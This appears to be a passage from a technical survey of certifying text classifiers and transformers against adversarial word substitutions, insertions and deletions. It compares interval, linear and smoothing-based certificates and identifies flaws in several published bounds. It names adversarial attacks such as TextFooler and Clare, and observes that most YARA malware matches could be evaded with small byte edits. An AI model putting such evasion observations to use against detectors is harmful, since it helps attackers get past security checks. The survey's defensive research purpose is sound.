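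Reading in order helps certification when an attacker can do more than replace words. A certifier can keep a separate region of states for each position in the text and each number of edits used so far, and build each region from earlier ones without listing the edited texts. In *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) let the user specify the string transformations an attacker can make. According to *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024), theirs was the only technique that could verify arbitrary combinations of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps, but it worked only on recursive models such as LSTMs. Current chatbots use transformers, which have a different structure.

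### Why attention is harder to bound

A transformer combines information from different words through attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three lists of numbers for every word: a query, a key and a value. To update a word, the head multiplies that word's query by every word's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for each word. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

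In a convolutional network, each layer multiplies uncertain quantities by fixed weights, which is easy to bound. In attention, the query and the key both change when an attacker changes words, so the head multiplies two uncertain quantities. It then multiplies the resulting attention weights by the values, which are also uncertain.

Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on such products because it ignores links between quantities. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1 for x times x, since it allows the first x to be 1 while the second is −1. The true range is 0 to 1. A similar problem arises whenever a word attends to itself, since the same embedding determines both its query and its key.

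The same problem recurs in the weighted average. A substitute may draw more attention than the original word but have a less favourable value. An interval certifier combines the higher attention with the more favourable value, although no permitted word has both. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that this problem limits any method that uses only the range of the scores and the range of the values. A better certificate has to track how scores and values vary together.

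Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, developed what they believed was the first method for verifying transformers. They bound each product between two planes instead of two numbers. If x is at least a and y is at least b, then (x − a)(y − b) cannot be negative. Multiplying out gives

xy ≥ bx + ay − ab.

The right-hand side is linear in x and y, and a similar argument gives an upper bound. Because the bounds are still functions of the input, matching terms can cancel in later calculations, which is impossible with intervals. Shi and colleagues report much tighter bounds than intervals give.

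A plane can still be a poor fit for a particular product. In the example of x times x, the lower bound becomes −2x − 1, which falls to −3 at x = 1, worse than the interval bound of −1. Using the upper ends of the ranges instead gives 2x − 1, which falls to −3 at x = −1. The average of the two planes is −1 everywhere. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) presents two ways to choose the lower bound. The first picks one of the two planes for each product by a quick rule, and the second searches for the mixture of planes that gives the best bound on the final scores.

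Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, used a shape called a zonotope, which represents each uncertain quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns. If x is 2 + e, where e is an unknown between −1 and 1, then x − x is exactly 0 because both copies contain the same e. Products of unknowns still need approximation. The certified radii were on average 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method. Bonaert and colleagues also certified transformers on long sequences in which each word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. Enumerating every version would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long, which implies far fewer versions than the 10³¹ of a typical IMDB review.

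Another difficulty is that the output of an attention head at each position depends on all the words, whereas an LSTM's state depends on the previous state and the current word. Following these dependencies backwards through every layer is slow and takes a lot of memory. Shi and colleagues therefore compute the bounds for attention in a forward pass and work backwards only through the other operations, which reduces the computation in the backward part by a factor equal to the length of the text.

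### Lists are easier than boxes

One might expect the discreteness of text to make all this worse. For a single attention head, Ataei proves the opposite. Suppose each word has a list of permitted substitutes, and fix the word whose query the head is using. Each candidate for another position j has a score sⱼ and a value hⱼ, where hⱼ measures what the word contributes to the quantity we want to bound. The head's output is

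Σ exp(sⱼ)hⱼ / Σ exp(sⱼ).

The softmax-weighted average of the hⱼ exceeds a number λ exactly when Σ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) is positive. Each term in that sum depends on only one word, so the certifier can pick the worst substitute for each position separately. It then tries different values of λ to narrow down the worst case. It repeats this procedure with every substitute for the word that supplies the query. For ten words with six options each, it computes about 330 scores instead of examining 60 million sentences.

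If each word varies over a box instead of a list, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two words. Ataei also proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always approximate the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's total range once the scores can move by a moderate amount. Certifiers that replace lists with boxes therefore turn an easy problem into a hard one, at least in the first layer.

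They have little choice after that layer, because attention mixes all ten words. The list of numbers at each position can then take up to 60 million different values, instead of the few it could take before. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, gave an exact method for entire networks, but only for a variant of the transformer that replaces softmax with a simpler function called sparsemax. Their method uses an optimisation program to find the largest safe radius. They tested it on warnings that a car is leaving its lane, a much smaller problem than language.

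Approximate bounds can loosen quickly with depth. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) propagated zonotopes through an artificial four-layer transformer, whose layers handled only 32 numbers, to certify statements about its attention. With an input radius of 0.005, this succeeded for 12.5% of one type of query at layer 2 and for none at layer 3. With a radius of 0.01, it succeeded for none at either layer. Approximating all the earlier layers in one step recovered the lost cases, but this method estimates the approximation error from 30 sampled points. Those points could miss the largest error, so the result is weaker than a proof.

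### Lipschitz bounds and attention

A Lipschitz constant would avoid layer-by-layer ranges altogether. A small example shows why standard attention has no finite one. Let each embedding be a single number that serves as query, key and value, and take three words with embeddings 0, t and −t. At the first word, all the scores are 0, so the weights are equal and the output is 0. Now raise the first embedding from 0 to a tiny number δ. The word at t gains attention, the word at −t loses it, and the output rises by about

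δ × (2t² + 1)/3.

The ratio of output change to input change is therefore 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. It has no upper limit because t can be as large as we like.

The growth in the bounds comes from multiplying queries by keys and attention weights by values, not from softmax. Ataei shows that when scores change, the total change in the attention weights is at most half the difference between the largest and smallest change in score, regardless of the number of words.

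In a working model the embeddings are bounded, so a finite constant exists over the inputs that can occur, but it can still grow with the length of the text. If all n positions give nearly all their attention to the same word, moving that word's value by a small distance moves every output by about the same distance. The ℓ2 norm of the combined change is then about √n times as large, or 100 times for a text of 10,000 words. The growth eventually levels off because, when attention scores are bounded, no single word can hold nearly all the attention in a very long text.

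These factors multiply across layers, and the certified radius shrinks in proportion. One Lipschitz method certifies text classifiers against edits, but it uses convolutional networks, which have no attention.

### The size of verified transformers

Liu and colleagues recently tested what bound propagation can handle, using ten classifiers trained on SST or Yelp reviews, with 140 verification tasks for each. Eight were transformers with one to six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compressed four-layer relative of BERT. The researchers also ran the method of Shi and colleagues on the same networks. The table gives the average time in seconds to find the largest certifiable radius for one SST task, on two graphics processors.

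| Network | Method of Shi and colleagues | Liu and colleagues, quick rule | Liu and colleagues, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.7 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.7 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 973.5 |
| TinyBERT (4 layers) | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281.1 |

With six layers, the search certified radii up to 3.6 times larger than the older method did, but it took about 16 minutes per task. The gain was small with one layer, which fits the idea that errors in the planes accumulate with depth.

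These tasks are much easier than the one Jia and colleagues set. The attacker can change the embedding of only one word, and only within a small ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes in its coordinates). Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the embedding gap is a problem for their radii, and they suggest combining their verifier with regions built around actual rewordings, like those of Casadio and colleagues.

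Each of the network's six layers has six weight matrices of 512 by 512 numbers, so the layers contain about 9.4 million weights in total. Li considers networks of up to one million weights best suited to bound propagation. A small chatbot with eight billion parameters is about 850 times larger than this network, and the largest openly released models, with around a trillion parameters, are about 100,000 times larger. Developers of the leading commercial chatbots generally do not publish their models' sizes.

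Parameter counts understate the difference. Even small chatbots commonly have around 30 layers, and the bounds loosen with each one. Prompts are also much longer than the sentences in SST. A head that compares every word with every other computes 400 scores for a text of 20 tokens and 100 million for one of 10,000 tokens. A verifier needs bounds on the products that make up each score. Training for tight bounds helped the 2019 classifiers, but it lowered the IMDB network's ordinary accuracy by 8 points. A chatbot's developer would have to accept some loss of accuracy too, and repeat at least part of a very expensive training run.

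Ataei's method has been applied to a larger model, GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters. It produced tighter bounds than linear bound propagation on every attention head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. But it treats each head separately. One head has about 200,000 weights, and a bound on its output does not limit how the other 143 heads and the rest of the network respond to an altered text.

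Certifiers that treat the network as a black box do not face this limit. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certified BERT-based classifiers against synonym swaps only a year after the first interval bounds for text, using a form of randomized smoothing that requires only the model's predictions.

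## Random smoothing when words are the unit of change

Randomized smoothing works on a model of any size because its proof relies only on counts of the labels that the model gives to randomly altered copies of a text. However, each certificate takes thousands of runs, and each run takes more compute on a larger model.

The Gaussian noise used for images has no direct meaning for tokens. Each token has a number, but the numbering is arbitrary, so adding 1 to the number for "good" could give "harbour". Adding noise to the embeddings avoids this problem, but it requires access to the model's internals and brings back the embedding gap.

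Fortunately, the proof doesn't depend on Gaussian noise. It needs some way of altering texts under which x and an attacked version x′ often produce the same copy. Suppose we can pair the random copies of x with those of x′ so that all but a share q of the pairs are identical. Identical copies get identical labels, whatever the network computes. If a share p of the copies of x get the leading label, then at least p − q of the copies of x′ get it too, and the label is safe if

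p − q > 1/2.

The size of q depends on how the certifier alters the text.

### Random synonyms

In SAFER, Ye and colleagues replace every word with a random entry from a list of up to 100 related words. An attacker can swap a word only for one on a separate, usually shorter list of synonyms. Swapping "good" for "decent" changes the random copies only to the extent that the two words' lists of related words differ. If the lists share 95 of their 100 entries, 95% of the copies can be paired. After three such swaps, 0.95³, or 86%, can still be paired, so q is 0.14 and the leading label needs more than 64% of the vote.

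Ye and colleagues let an attacker change every word at once. Their guarantee can still hold because many of the lists overlap completely. If the lists overlapped by only 99%, a hundred swaps would leave just 37% of the copies paired, and no vote is large enough to make up for that. Ye and colleagues build the lists by following chains of synonyms, and when a linked group has 100 words or fewer, every word in it gets the whole group as its list. Swaps within that group then have no effect on the random copies.

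The length limit on the lists therefore strongly affects accuracy. With a limit of 20 words, a convolutional network classified 88.5% of IMDB reviews correctly but had a certified accuracy of 65.6%. With 100 words, the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%. With 1,000 words, they fell to 67.5% and 65.1%, presumably because the random copies no longer resembled the review. Jia and colleagues had an extreme version of this problem when they merged all linked words.

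On the same synonym lists, interval bounds certified 79.7% of IMDB reviews, slightly less than SAFER did with the same type of network. Switching to BERT, which interval bounds could not handle, produced a larger gain, raising SAFER's certified accuracy to 87.35%. An ordinary BERT classifier scored 91% on unaltered reviews and 20.1% under attack by TextFooler. On Amazon reviews, which have five labels instead of two, SAFER certified only 24.9%, compared with 14.0% for interval bounds.

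Each certificate used 5,000 random copies and has at most a 1% chance of being wrong. Ye and colleagues proved that no better bound is possible from the vote shares alone. The certificates cover only swaps on the attacker's list, not misspellings or unlisted synonyms.

### Differential privacy over substitutions

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) takes its bound from research on database privacy. A randomized program is differentially private if changing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. The paper's method, WordDP, treats a sentence as the database and its words as the records. If every permitted attack changes each label's average score by at most a factor of e^ε, the top label is safe when its average score is more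 than e^(2ε) times the second-highest. With two labels, the top label needs a score above 0.73 for ε = 0.5 and above 0.95 for ε = 1.5.

WordDP samples sentences that differ from the input by at most a set number of synonym swaps. It then averages the classifier's scores, giving more weight to sentences whose scores are close to the input's. The certificate is meant to cover the same number of swaps.

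The argument has a gap. Differential privacy requires the program to choose from the same pool of sentences for x and x′. But the classifier receives only the attacked text, x′, and samples around it. The pools around x and x′ differ unless the limit allows every replaceable word to change.

Suppose a review has 100 words, each with one synonym, and at most one word may be swapped. The classifier calls the review favourable if a particular word is "good" and unfavourable if it is "decent". About 99% of the sampled sentences keep "good", so the favourable score is about 0.99 and easily passes the test for ε = 0.5. The method therefore certifies that no single swap can change the label, but changing "good" to "decent" reverses the scores.

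Wang, Tang and colleagues plot certified accuracy for a small LSTM without listing the values. On IMDB it approaches zero at an ε of around 1.5. They also attacked the inputs that had received certificates, and at the best setting the classifier labelled 97.2% of the attacked IMDB reviews correctly but only 71.9% of the attacked AG News texts. The certificates for the misclassified texts may still be valid, because the attack drew its replacements from WordNet and may have used words outside the certified lists. WordDP took 6 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 230 for SAFER.

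### Random masking

Both methods need to know the attacker's synonyms in advance. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, RanMASK, that avoids this by hiding words instead of replacing them. It keeps a random selection of the words in each copy and puts a blank marker in place of the rest. The classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

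Suppose a text has L words, each copy keeps k of them, and an attacker has changed r. If a copy keeps none of the changed words, it is the same for the original and the attacked text. There are C(L, k) ways to choose which k words to keep, and C(L − r, k) of them avoid every changed word. The chance that a copy keeps at least one changed word is therefore

q = 1 − C(L − r, k) / C(L, k),

and the label is safe if p − q is above one half.

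Suppose a text has 20 words, each copy keeps two of them, and the top label gets 0.9 of the vote. There are 190 possible pairs of words. If the attacker changes four words, 120 pairs avoid them all, so q is 70/190, or 0.368. The label keeps at least 0.9 − 0.368 = 0.532 of the vote, which is still a majority, so it is safe. If the attacker changes five, only 105 pairs avoid them and the guaranteed share falls to 0.453, so the certified radius is four words.

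The attacker can put anything in those four positions, including misspellings such as "fo0tba1l" and words that aren't in any synonym list. But the certificate also covers replacing "good" with "awful", which should change the label of a short review. None of the bounds in this section covers deletions or ordinary insertions.

If each copy keeps a random k of the text's L words, a changed word appears in a share k/L of the copies. Certifying robustness to even one changed word therefore requires hiding more than half the text. For long texts, five changes require hiding more than 87% of the words, and ten changes more than 93%, even if the vote is unanimous.

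### The tighter bound in RanMASK

The basic bound assumes that every copy containing a changed word voted for the leading label and might now switch. Some of those copies may have voted for another label already, and the leading label can't lose votes it never had. Zeng and colleagues therefore multiply q by β, the share of the copies keeping a changed position that voted for the leading label before the attack. The condition becomes

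p − βq > 1/2.

This is correct if β refers to the positions the attacker changes. The certifier doesn't know those positions, so Zeng and colleagues estimated β for random positions, although an attacker doesn't choose positions at random. They found that the estimate was close to the overall vote share p and used p in place of β.

For the 20-word text with a vote share of 0.8, the tighter bound certifies four changes, because 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.368 is 0.505, still a majority. A share of 0.8 means that 152 of the 190 pairs vote for the label. If the label depends heavily on four words, all 70 pairs containing at least one of them could be among those 152. An attacker who changes those four words can then remove 70 votes, leaving 82, or 43%, so the label can change despite the certificate. The basic bound gives the same 43%, so it correctly does not certify four changes. With β replaced by p, RanMASK's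 radius is an estimate of robustness to changes in typical positions and no longer a proof.

The radii that Zeng and colleagues published also appear to be one word too large. Their procedure, as printed, raises the number of changed words until the test fails, then returns that number instead of the last one that passed. They report that at least half the texts in AG News are certified against changes to any five words, and at least half of those in SST2, the two-label version of SST, against changes to any two.

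The results show the same error. Zeng and colleagues report a median radius of one for SST2 with 20% of words hidden, but a changed word then remains visible in about 80% of the copies, so at most 20% of the votes are guaranteed to stay the same. If the printed procedure produced all the results, the headline radii should be four words and one word. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) reran RanMASK on AG News with 80% of words hidden and found a median radius of two, while Zeng and colleagues had reported three.

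### What masking costs in accuracy

In the worked example, the classifier has to judge a text from two words out of twenty. SST2 sentences average about 19 words, and when Zeng and colleagues hid 90% of the words, accuracy fell to 49.6%, no better than chance. At that rate, if "love" is the only favourable word in a sentence, nine copies in ten don't contain it. Accuracy was 81.4% with 80% of the words hidden and 92.4% with 20% hidden.

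News topics are easier to recognise from fragments because many words in an article indicate the same topic. AG News texts have about 43 words, so hiding 90% leaves about four, yet accuracy was still 91.1%. Longer texts also help because more words stay visible at the same masking rate.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues found the same contrast in texts of similar length. IMDB reviews and the emails in a spam collection both average about 230 words. With 90% of words hidden, RanMASK had a median radius of two words on the reviews and six on the emails. Its accuracy was 86.9% on the reviews, compared with 93.5% for an ordinary classifier, but the gap was much smaller on the emails, at 97.7% compared with 98.0%.

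The results below refer to very different perturbation sets, so a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean a better method.

| Method and model | Texts | Changes covered | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER, BERT | IMDB | every word, listed synonyms only | 87.4% certified accuracy |
| SAFER, convolutional network | IMDB | every word, listed synonyms only | 81.2% certified accuracy |
| SAFER, convolutional network | Amazon | every word, listed synonyms only | 24.9% certified accuracy |
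| RanMASK, RoBERTa | AG News | any 5 words (probably 4) | at least half of texts |
| RanMASK, RoBERTa | SST2 | any 2 words (probably 1) | at least half of texts |
| RanMASK, 2024 re-run | IMDB | any 2 words | at least half of texts |
| RanMASK, 2024 re-run | spam emails | any 6 words | at least half of texts |

RoBERTa is a later relative of BERT. The RanMASK figures from Zeng and colleagues also depend on replacing β with p.

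Developers relying only on attack tests could have chosen to mask far fewer words. With only 5% of words masked, a BERT version of RanMASK classified 68.6% of AG News texts correctly under attack by TextFooler. When Zeng and colleagues averaged the classifier's scores instead of counting votes, accuracy fell to 13.2%. TextFooler searches for swaps that slightly lower the score of the correct label, and a nearly unanimous vote hides those small changes. An attacker who didn't rely on them could fool the classifier much more often, and the basic bound certifies nothing at that masking rate.

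### Filling in the blanks before the vote

A classifier that has never seen blanked-out text handles it badly. Zeng and colleagues solve this by training a new classifier for each masking rate. Another option is denoising, in which a language model fills in the blanks before an ordinary classifier labels the text. *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) uses one BERT model to fill the blanks and another to classify the result. SelfDenoise, also from 2024, uses a large language model to fill the blanks.

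The certificate remains valid when a language model fills the blanks, even though nobody can prove that the model will fill them sensibly, provided that it sees only the masked text. Identical masked copies then lead to completed texts from the same distribution, even if the model picks words at random. The certifier can treat the filling model and the classifier as one larger classifier, and the masking bound applies to any classifier. Poor completions can lower the vote share and shrink the radius, but they can't make a certificate false.

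The guarantee covers the combined system only while neither model changes. If a company replaces the language model behind its online service, earlier certificates no longer apply.

Better filling also can't raise the limit set by the masking rate. If two words of a 20-word text are kept, even a unanimous vote certifies only five changes. Gietz and Kalita masked 30% of the words in their experiments. At that rate a changed word survives in 70% of the copies, so a valid masking certificate would need a much higher rate. They also rely on the bound from Zeng and colleagues, and better filling doesn't fix that bound's problem with β.

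### CluCERT

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, try to get larger radii by cleaning up the copies before the vote. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance and drops the least important ones.
2. The program hides some of the remaining words and replaces them with synonyms, mostly from WordNet.
3. It converts the altered copies to embeddings, groups similar ones into clusters, and counts only the votes in the largest cluster.

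The third step should remove copies whose meaning has changed, which would make the vote more lopsided and the radius larger. Wang, Jin and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT-3.5 on 2,000 examples from each of three datasets, using 1,000 copies per example. One of the datasets was GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They gave the two comparison methods the same shortened texts. The table shows the average radius, measured in words.

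| Method | SST2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain over RanMASK comes from the synonyms. Clustering adds only about a tenth of a word.

CluCERT's synonym step invalidates the masking proof. Suppose an attacker changes "good" to "awful". In RanMASK, every copy that hides this word is the same as it was before the attack. CluCERT looks up synonyms of the hidden word, so it may put "terrible" in the blank. The attacker's change can then affect every copy, and one changed word can change the result of the vote. The stated bound accounts for imperfect replacement by multiplying q by a factor γ between 0 and 1, called semantic recovery stability. But γ cannot increase q, and accounting for the attacker's effect on the replacements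 requires a larger q. The bound would hold if the attacker could use only words with the same list of replacements, as in SAFER's closed groups, but Wang, Jin and colleagues state it for any replacement.

The theorem about clustering assumes that clustering raises the leading label's vote share and lowers the others, and concludes that the radius grows. It doesn't account for how an attack affects the filtered vote. Suppose 600 of 1,000 copies fall in the largest cluster and 540 of those vote for the leading label, a share of 90%. If q is 0.3, an attack can alter 300 copies. Subtracting 0.3 from 0.9 would leave the label with 60% of the vote, but all 300 altered copies may be among those 540, which would leave it with 240 of 600 votes, or 40%. The attack could also change which cluster is largest.

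The radius also counts changes to the shortened text, while an attacker edits the full text. Changing one word of the full text could alter the language model's ranking and so change several words of the shortened text.

For these reasons, CluCERT's radii are better read as estimates of stability than as certified radii. On GSM8K, a valid certificate against any one-word change would often be undesirable, because the model would have to give the same answer after "five apples" became "nine apples".

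CluCERT runs about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise, mainly because it looks up synonyms instead of using a language model to fill the blanks. A faster model for filling the blanks could save some of that time without invalidating the proof, as long as it receives only the masked text.

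## Covering insertions and deletions when length varies

A masking certificate covers replacing a few words with any others, but not adding words. Suppose a certificate for "the film was good" covers any two substitutions. Its perturbation set contains only four-word texts, so it doesn't cover "Honestly the film was good", even though the extra word is harmless. Padding the shorter text with a blank at the end makes the lengths equal, but the inserted word shifts all the others, so the texts differ at all five positions, more than the certificate covers.

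Attack programs such as Clare and BAE-I, a variant of BAE, can insert words. In an example from Huang and colleagues, Clare got a spam email past a classifier by adding two words. A useful certificate therefore has to cover texts of different lengths, which means measuring change by edit distance.

### Deleting words at random

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, extended randomized smoothing to edit distance. They are a different group from the one that applied interval bounds to text in 2019. They designed RS-Del for malware detectors that read a program as a string of bytes, but it works on any sequence, including a list of words.

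The procedure makes thousands of copies of a text. In each copy, it deletes each word independently with probability p and leaves no blanks where the deleted words were. A classifier trained on texts shortened this way labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

Deletions alone can protect against insertions and substitutions because, as with masking, the proof only requires the original and the attacked text to produce the same copies often enough. For example, deletions can reduce both "the film was good" and "honestly the film was good" to "film good", which the classifier has to give the same label in both cases.

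Let μ be the leading label's share of the vote on the original text. With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the worst that one edit can do depends on its type:

- **Insertion.** The new word is missing from 90% of the longer text's copies, and those copies follow the same distribution as copies of the original. The label wins 95% of them, so it keeps at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 of the vote.
- **Deletion.** The copies of the original that happen to lack the deleted word make up 90% of the total, and they follow the same distribution as copies of the shorter text. The other labels hold 5% of the original vote. Even if all of that falls within the 90%, it makes up only 0.05/0.9 of it, or 5.6%, so the leading label keeps at least 0.944.
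- **Substitution.** If we delete the same positions from both texts, the copies are identical whenever the changed word is gone, which happens in 90% of cases. The label can lose the other 10%, so it keeps at least 0.85.

Substitution does the most damage because it leaves an unmatched word in both texts, while the other two edits leave one in only one text. After r substitutions, a pair of copies is certain to match only if all r changed words are gone, which has probability pʳ. The leading label therefore keeps at least

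μ − 1 + pʳ

of the vote. Write ν for the share it needs, which is normally one half. The certified radius is the largest r for which the bound still reaches ν:

r = ⌊log(1 + ν − μ) / log p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For p = 0.9, μ = 0.95 and ν = 0.5, this is log 0.55 / log 0.9, or 5.67, so the certificate covers five edits. After five, the label still has at least 0.95 − 1 + 0.590 = 0.540 of the vote. After six, the guarantee falls to 0.481.

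For a mixture of edits, the proof compares the two texts using their longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both in the same order. For "the film was good" and "film was good fun", it is "film was good". Any copy made only of words from that list could have come from either text. Huang and colleagues show that no mixture of r edits lowers the guaranteed share further than r substitutions do.

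If an attacker can already substitute words, covering insertions and deletions as well therefore leaves the certified radius unchanged. In the example, the vote would certify six edits instead of five if the attacker could only insert words, and 21 if the attacker could only delete them. The radius is also close to what masking gives. In the earlier example of a 20-word text with 90% of its words hidden and a vote share of 0.9, masking certified four substitutions. Deletion at the same rate and vote share certifies four edits of any type.

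The bound is not the best possible, so the true radius may be larger than the certified one. Cohen and colleagues could find the exact worst-case classifier for images, but doing the same here would require the probability of every possible remainder, which is hard to compute because different deletions can leave the same words. For example, "the best of the best" can be reduced to "the best" in three ways.

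### Tests on malware

Malware detection suits this kind of certificate better than most language tasks do. A few changed bytes rarely turn a malicious program into a harmless one, and attackers have a clear reason to evade detection.

On a collection of Windows programs, the detector's accuracy was 98.9% without smoothing and 96.5% with smoothing that deleted 99.5% of the bytes. At that deletion rate, the median certified radius was 137 bytes, only about 0.06% of a typical file, and certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes was 91%. Each certificate took on the order of a thousand runs of the detector, while checking every possible alteration of up to 128 bytes would take more than 10³⁰⁸. For comparison, Huang and colleagues examined YARA, a widely used tool that finds malware by matching patterns. In a sample of files, 83% of its matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker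 could avoid most of them by editing fewer than 128 bytes in each file.

By the formula, the radius is largest when every copy votes the same way. Then μ is 1 and the radius is log 0.5 / log p, rounded down. For p = 0.995, this maximum is 138 bytes, just above the median that Huang and colleagues measured. The votes on a typical file must have been nearly unanimous, so only a higher deletion rate or a lower threshold could have increased its radius much.

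Changing the threshold is useful because an attacker wants malware to pass as harmless but has little reason to make harmless software look dangerous. By lowering the threshold ν for the malicious label, Huang and colleagues raised that label's median radius to as much as 582 bytes without losing accuracy. At this deletion rate, a radius that large implies a threshold of about 5%, so the detector flags a file if roughly one copy in twenty looks malicious. A file then needs about 95% of the vote to be labeled harmless, and harmless files get a much smaller radius. A spam filter could use the same approach.

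The smoothed detector did better than the ordinary one against four of six published attacks. Most of those attacks made many more edits than any certificate covered.

### From bytes to words

CERT-ED, from 2024, applies random deletion to text classifiers with more than two labels. RS-Del requires the leading label to keep a majority. For CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues also put an upper limit on the runner-up's share μ′, which gives a radius of

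r = ⌊log(1 − (μ − μ′)/2) / log p⌋.

With two labels, this is the same as the earlier formula. With more than two, the leading label can be certified without a majority. For example, if p is 0.9 and the leading label has 45% of the vote and the runner-up has 15%, the radius is one.

Huang and colleagues compared CERT-ED with RanMASK on five text datasets. Both methods used the same RoBERTa model, and CERT-ED deleted the same share of words that RanMASK hid. Two of the datasets, LUN and SatNews, test whether a classifier can recognise unreliable or satirical news.

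| Texts | Average words | Share hidden or deleted | Accuracy without smoothing | RanMASK: accuracy, median radius | CERT-ED: accuracy, median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.9%, 2 | 93.3%, 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 86.9%, 2 | 88.3%, 2 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.7%, 6 | 97.8%, 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 97.9%, 6 | 98.3%, 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 90.1%, 7 | 92.1%, 8 |

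CERT-ED and RanMASK certify nearly identical radii, but RanMASK's cover only substitutions. CERT-ED is slightly more accurate on the four collections of longer texts and slightly less accurate on AG News. Huang and colleagues suggest that RanMASK's blanks help with short texts because they preserve the length, but that hundreds of blanks may confuse a classifier. On IMDB, RanMASK's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance, with 95% of the words masked, while CERT-ED reached 85.6% with 95% deleted. CERT-ED's copies are also much shorter, so it certified an IMDB review in 3.3 seconds, compared with 13.3 for RanMASK.

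Results against actual attacks were less clear. CERT-ED did better against all three attacks that alter words or characters in place. But against BAE-I on IMDB, it classified only 71.1% of reviews correctly, compared with 81.9% for RanMASK, which has no certificate for insertions. Huang and colleagues stopped each attack after ten minutes and counted a timeout as a success for the defence, so faster classifiers faced more thorough attacks. On AG News, the Clare attack averaged 8,891 queries to CERT-ED and 4,253 to RanMASK. The comparison therefore partly measures each system's speed, which doesn't affect the certificates.

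### How text length limits the radius

A higher deletion rate raises the maximum radius but leaves less text to classify. The table shows CERT-ED's accuracy and median radius as the rate rises. Its second column gives the maximum radius, which requires a unanimous vote.

| Words deleted | Highest possible radius | AG News (38 words) | IMDB (231 words) | Spam emails (228 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
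| 80% | 3 | 93.3%, 2 | 89.6%, 1 | 97.8%, 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 91.7%, 3 | 88.3%, 2 | 97.8%, 6 |
| 95% | 13 | 87.8%, 3 | 85.6%, 3 | 97.8%, 10 |
| 99% | 68 | 25.1%, 0 | 68.0%, 6 | 84.2%, 25 |

At a 99% deletion rate, about two-thirds of the copies of a typical AG News text contain no words, so the classifier can only guess among four topics and its accuracy is about 25%. The longer spam-detection texts keep two or three words on average, which is often enough to recognise spam.

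Certified radii differ here between reviews and emails of similar length, as they did under masking, so length isn't the only factor. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change a review's meaning. The verdict may depend on one adjective, so a small radius on IMDB is partly the right result.

A single deletion rate works poorly when texts vary in length. At p = 0.9, a 300-word review keeps 30 words on average, but a 10-word sentence keeps one. About 35% of the sentence's copies are empty, and they all get whatever label the classifier assigns to an empty text. If that label is wrong, the right one can't get more than 65% of the vote, and the radius can't exceed one. The review could probably lose more than 90% of its words and still be recognisable, so the fixed rate gives it a smaller radius than it could have.

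### Adjusting the deletion rate

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the deletion rate depend on the number of words n. In their experiments, the basic version used

rate = max(p₀, 1 − k/n),

where p₀ is a minimum rate and k is the number of words that a text of average length keeps at that rate. For IMDB with p₀ = 0.9, k is 23. A review of 460 words then loses 95% of its words instead of 90% and keeps 23 on average instead of 46. The highest possible radius rises from six to about 13.

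Texts shorter than average still lose 90% of their words, so this version doesn't help the 10-word sentence. Huang and colleagues set this minimum deletion rate because a low rate would leave short texts with a radius of zero. A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into groups by length. For each group, it searches for the number of words to keep that gives the largest radius while still meeting a target for certified accuracy on training data.

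Varying the rate invalidates the earlier proof. If an attacker adds a word to the 460-word review, the rate rises from 0.95 to about 0.9501. A copy of the new text that lacks the added word can still match a copy of the original, but the two no longer have the same probability, so a certifier that used the old formula would be unsound.

Huang and colleagues repair the proof by using the fact that a copy's change in probability depends only on how many words it keeps. When the rate rises, copies that keep many words become rarer and those that keep few become more common. The certifier can't identify which copies voted for the leading label, so it uses the worst case and assigns those votes to the copies whose probability falls most. It selects copies in order of length until they account for the label's known share of the vote, then adds up their probabilities under the new rate. This sum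 is a lower limit on the label's share after the attack. A similar calculation gives an upper limit for the runner-up.

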